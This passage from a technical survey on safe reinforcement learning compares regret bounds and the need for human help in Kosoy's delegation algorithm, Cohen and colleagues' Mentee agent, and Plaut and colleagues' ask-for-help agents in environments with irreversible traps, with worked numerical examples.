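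The rest of the proof concerns reward. Neither the agent nor the advisor does lasting damage while the true hypothesis remains, so mistakes reduce reward only temporarily. If the agent earns less than it could in a period without delegations, the rewards it sees give it evidence about which hypothesis is true, and this can also happen only a limited number of times.

Write H for the effective horizon 1/(1−γ), A for the number of actions and c for roughly the most reward that a mistake without permanent effects can cost. As a fraction of the highest possible value, the regret averaged over the hypotheses is at most a constant times

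ηN + c/d + √(d ln N/(ηH)) + (d ln N/(η²H)) × (1/p + A).

The term ηN accounts for the risk of discarding the true hypothesis, after which the agent may lose everything. The likelihood rule for stochastic environments had a risk of the same form, z(|M| − 1). The second term is the loss from changing plans at the start of each period, the third is the loss from following wrong hypotheses, and the last is the loss from periods that delegation interrupts.

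The threshold η cannot stay fixed as the horizon grows, because any fixed chance of a trap makes regret grow in proportion to time. A 0.1% chance of losing all reward costs 1,000 units on average over a million steps and 10,000 over ten million. But a lower threshold means more delegations. Kosoy lets η fall as H^(−1/4) and the period length d grow as H^(1/4), which makes all four terms shrink at the same rate. For every hypothesis on the list, the regret is then at most of the order of

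( N⁶ ln N × (1/p + A) × (c + 1) / H )^(1/4).

With probability tending to one, the agent can keep the number of delegations to little more than the order of H^(1/4), where H is the horizon. A horizon 10,000 times as long requires about ten times as many delegations, so the agent delegates on a much smaller share of the steps.

The bound is very loose for short horizons. With ten hypotheses, four actions, p = 0.1 and c = 20, the numerator is about 680 million. Even if the unknown constant were 1, the bound would allow the agent to lose everything unless its effective horizon exceeded 680 million steps. With two hypotheses, the horizon would have to exceed only about 13,000 steps. The designer must also set the algorithm's parameters for a particular γ in advance.

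Both conditions on the advisor matter. If the advisor never presses a good button out of timidity, the agent concludes that the button is fatal and stays at 0.8 per step. A careless advisor is more dangerous. If the advisor presses a fatal button by mistake, the agent ends up in the trap and also rules out the true hypothesis, because under every hypothesis on its list the advisor never makes such a mistake.

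### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Kosoy's algorithm requires a finite list of hypotheses, but Cohen and colleagues designed their 2020 agent, Mentee, for the class of all computable environments. They had shown that asymptotically optimal agents end up destroyed or incapacitated in this setting. Mentee has separate beliefs about the environment and the mentor's policy. At each step, it either takes the action with the highest expected value under its current beliefs or lets the mentor act.

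The probability of deferring to the mentor is

Σₘ Σₖ 1/(m²(m+1)) × min( 1, (η/m) × G(m, k) ),

where m runs over all positive whole numbers, k runs from 0 to m − 1, and η is now a constant that the designer chooses. G(m, k) is the amount that Mentee expected to learn, k steps ago, from following the mentor for m steps. It includes information about both the environment and the mentor. Inq used a similar formula but chose the most informative plan itself, whereas Mentee considers only what the mentor would probably do. The weights add up to 1, so Mentee would always defer if there were enough to learn over every length of time.

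Two theorems hold with probability 1, provided that the horizon is bounded, the mentor's policy is among those Mentee considers, and its initial beliefs have finite entropy. The probability of deferring tends to zero, and in the long run Mentee's value is at least the mentor's:

lim inf [ V(π, hₜ) − V(π_m, hₜ) ] ≥ 0 as t → ∞,

where π is Mentee's policy and π_m is the mentor's. The mentor doesn't have to be good at the task, and Mentee may surpass it.

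Since there is only a finite amount to learn, Mentee eventually expects to learn almost nothing more from the mentor. Its predictions about the mentor's policy are then accurate, and so are its predictions about its own. Let ξ be its mixture of hypotheses, π_b the best policy under ξ and e the largest remaining error in predicted value. Then

V(π_b, h) ≥ V(π_b, h; ξ) − e ≥ V(π_m, h; ξ) − e ≥ V(π_m, h) − 2e.

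Mentee follows π_b whenever it doesn't defer, which is almost always by then.

This guarantee again starts from the history that the agent has produced. If Mentee falls into a trap, the mentor could do no better from there, so the inequality still holds. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that only the agent's exploration is guaranteed to be safe, and only if the mentor is safe. Mentee may still destroy itself when it acts on a mistaken belief.

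For example, suppose the button is fatal, but Mentee starts with a 90% belief that it is good. Pressing it then has an expected value of 9, compared with 8 for the machine, so Mentee presses the button the first time it doesn't defer. Watching the mentor avoid the button for a thousand steps wouldn't change this, because Mentee treats the mentor's policy and the environment as independent. It learns from the mentor's choices how the mentor behaves, but nothing about the button. In Kosoy's algorithm, the same choices are evidence about the button because each hypothesis links the advisor's behavior to the environment.

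### The experiment with Mentee

Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee in the 10 × 10 grids with traps where the asymptotically optimal agents failed. The nearest cell with a reward was at least five moves from the start. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Mentee was not given this policy, and considered all 15¹⁰⁰ policies that pick at random from some set of directions in each cell.

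Mentee earned more reward on average over 20 runs than Inq, BayesExp, Thompson sampling and the mentor. It deferred to the mentor on only about 6.7% of steps, although the researchers note that its probability of deferring fell slowly.

Mentee's beliefs probably contributed to its safety. Like the other agents, it started out believing that any cell might well be a trap, and the penalty for a trap was far larger than the reward any cell could give. An agent that maximizes expected reward under those beliefs should avoid unknown cells even without a mentor. It would also be unlikely to find a reward, which the mentor's random walks helped with. Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling are also Bayesian and had no mentor, but all three explore on their own. The experiment didn't include a Bayesian agent that simply maximized expected reward without a mentor, which would have helped separate the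 effect of the beliefs from that of the mentor. It also didn't test what happens when Mentee starts out wrongly confident that something dangerous is safe.

### Avoiding catastrophe by asking for help

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, object to judging an agent only by what it does after its mistakes. They group this approach, which includes asymptotic optimality, with methods that assume all errors are recoverable. In the same group they put the reward guarantees of earlier work with mentors, including Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), whose agent combines Bayesian beliefs and pessimism with requests for help. A mentor gives a pessimistic agent a way to act when every option is dangerous under some hypothesis, which the filter does not, but this kind of guarantee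 still doesn't count the reward lost through an early mistake.

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) consider an agent that faces a new situation at each of T steps. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent's chance of surviving all T steps is the product of these probabilities for the actions it takes. The agent never sees the probabilities and can learn only by asking a mentor, who shows what they would do. The aim is for the difference between the mentor's chance of survival and the agent's to approach zero as T grows, while the agent asks for help on a shrinking share of steps.

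The agent can't ask about every situation, so it has to use what it learned in similar ones. Each situation is a point in a space with n dimensions, such as the size and density of a spot on an X-ray. The main assumption, called **local generalization**, is that

| μ(x, π_m(x)) − μ(x, π_m(x′)) | ≤ L × (distance between x and x′),

where μ(x, a) is now the probability that action a avoids catastrophe in situation x, and L is a constant that the agent doesn't need to know. In words, doing in x what the mentor would do in a similar situation x′ is nearly as safe as doing what the mentor would do in x.

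Plaut and colleagues prove that this assumption is not enough. If an agent asks on a vanishing share of steps, its disadvantage relative to the mentor can approach 1, even when the mentor is perfectly safe. They divide the interval from 0 to 1 into many sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other carries a small risk, and the agent cannot infer which is which from other sections. With 10,000 sections and L = 1, the wrong action carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000. Suppose an agent asks in 1,000 of the sections and guesses in the rest, where it is wrong half the time. Over a million steps, it takes about 450,000 wrong actions, and its chance of survival is about e^(−11.25), or roughly 0.001%.

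To rule out such cases, they assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is learnable in the ordinary prediction setting. One version requires the class to have a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible predictor. For a class of N policies, this is at most log₂ N, the mistake bound of the halving algorithm. Another version requires only a finite VC dimension, which is a weaker condition, but also requires that situations not concentrate too heavily in any small region.

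With two actions to choose between, the agent does the following at each step:

1. Predict the mentor's action with a standard learning algorithm.
2. Look for an earlier situation within a distance r where the agent asked for help because the situation was unfamiliar and the mentor took the predicted action. If there is none, ask the mentor and copy the answer.
3. If there is one, take the predicted action.
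4. Ask at random on a small share of steps to keep improving the predictions.

This method needs both the predictor and step 2. If n = 1, L = 1, r = 0.001 and the agent asks at random on about 3.2% of a million steps, its predictor makes about 32 mistakes, ignoring constants and logarithms. Any of these could be fatal without step 2, which limits the added risk from each to 0.001 by requiring that the mentor took the same action in a situation at most 0.001 away. The total added risk is then at most about 3.2%. If the agent dropped the predictor and copied any nearby answer, it could add a risk of up to 0.001 at every one of the million steps, and it would almost certainly fail.

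These numbers use the settings in the 2025 paper. With the 2024 settings, the added risk would be about 1% and the agent would need help on about 10% of steps, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

### From survival to reward

In 2024, Plaut and colleagues left open whether an agent could also earn a high total reward in a Markov decision process with irreversible actions and no resets. They answered this question in 2025 with essentially the same approach. They start the mentor and the agent in the same state, let each follow its own path for T steps, and compare their total rewards. If the mentor goes to heaven and the agent to hell, the agent's regret is T − 1, even though the agent makes only one ε-error.

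Their Theorem 10 says that, under assumptions like those above, both the regret and the number of requests for help are at most of the order of

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)),

leaving out logarithms and factors for L, the complexity of the policy class and the range of states the agent encounters. The number of states may be infinite. Local generalization now concerns the next state: copying the mentor's action from a similar state must lead to nearly the same probabilities.

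The proof splits regret into two parts. The first is the difference in reward between the mentor's and the agent's actions in the states that the agent visits. The second is how much less reward the mentor's actions would earn in those states than in the states that the mentor visits. Each time the agent departs from the mentor, the probabilities of its later states shift slightly, and the earlier result limits the sum of these shifts to about T^(−1/(2n+2)). In the worst case, every departure does permanent damage and each shift lowers the reward by up to 1 unit at every remaining step, so the second part of the regret is at most about T times that sum.

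The share of steps on which the agent asks for help falls as T^(−1/(2n+2)). The table leaves out constants and logarithms.

| Dimensions | Share of steps with help, T = one million | Share of steps with help, T = one trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 10% | 1% |
| 10 | 53% | 28% |

The average regret per step falls at the same rate. With ten dimensions, the agent still relies heavily on help after a trillion steps, because it has to ask about every region of a very large space. Plaut and colleagues point out that an earlier regret bound for infinite state spaces has the same exponent, even though it assumed that all errors are recoverable. The slow rate is therefore not limited to environments with traps. They suggest that data collected in advance could reduce the number of requests for help.

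The guarantee can fail if the right action changes abruptly. Suppose a robot can safely move forward when it is 1.001 meters from a cliff but not when it is 0.999 meters away. If it copies at the nearer position what the mentor did at the farther one, a safe step becomes fatal. The positions differ by only 0.002 meters, so L must be at least 500, and the regret bound is 500 times as large. If the change is completely abrupt, no L is large enough. Plaut and colleagues reply that a good description of the states would not treat those two positions as similar. But the agent must then measure similarity correctly, which they compare to having a perfect detector for unfamiliar inputs, a major open problem. Their 2024 paper shows that if any departure from the mentor's action is fatal, the problem can be unsolvable even for a policy class with finite VC dimension.

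### What the helper has to know

The guarantees differ in what they require of the helper and in what they compare the agent with.

| Proposal | Requirement for the helper | Performance guaranteed | Need for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic filter (Sunehag and Hutter) | No helper | Few errors among the actions that remain | None |
| Delegation (Kosoy) | Does no lasting damage and sometimes acts optimally | Near the optimal policy, from the first step | About H^(1/4) steps |
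| Mentee (Cohen and colleagues) | Follows a policy that Mentee considers possible | At least the mentor's value, from Mentee's own history | Probability tends to zero, no rate given |
| Asking for help (Plaut and colleagues, 2025) | Follows a policy from a learnable class that allows local generalization | Near the mentor's total reward, from the first step | About T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) steps |

Kosoy's agent can do much better than its advisor because it uses the advisor to find out which actions are safe and learns from experience which of them are best. This requires a finite list of hypotheses that contains the truth about both the environment and the advisor. Plaut and colleagues say the agent's regret bound grows linearly with the number of states, but the published theorem contains no such factor. The bound does grow as N^1.5, where N is the number of hypotheses.

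Plaut and colleagues' agent doesn't need a list of environments, but it doesn't use rewards either. It learns to act like the mentor and cannot find out that another action would be better. If the mentor never presses a good button, the agent will press it only by mistake.

Matching a mentor helps little if the mentor is reckless. A mentor with a 0.001% chance of catastrophe at each step has only about a 0.005% chance of surviving a million steps, so an agent could match it by failing almost immediately. Plaut and colleagues write that if no mentor is almost always safe, "perhaps it is better to avoid the application altogether".

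Low regret relative to an ignorant mentor doesn't ensure good performance. Suppose the mentor in the heaven and hell example doesn't know which action is right and always picks a₁. An agent that copies this mentor has no regret relative to it in either environment, including the one where both end up in hell. Kosoy's theorem doesn't apply to this mentor, because a₁ does lasting damage in one of the two environments.
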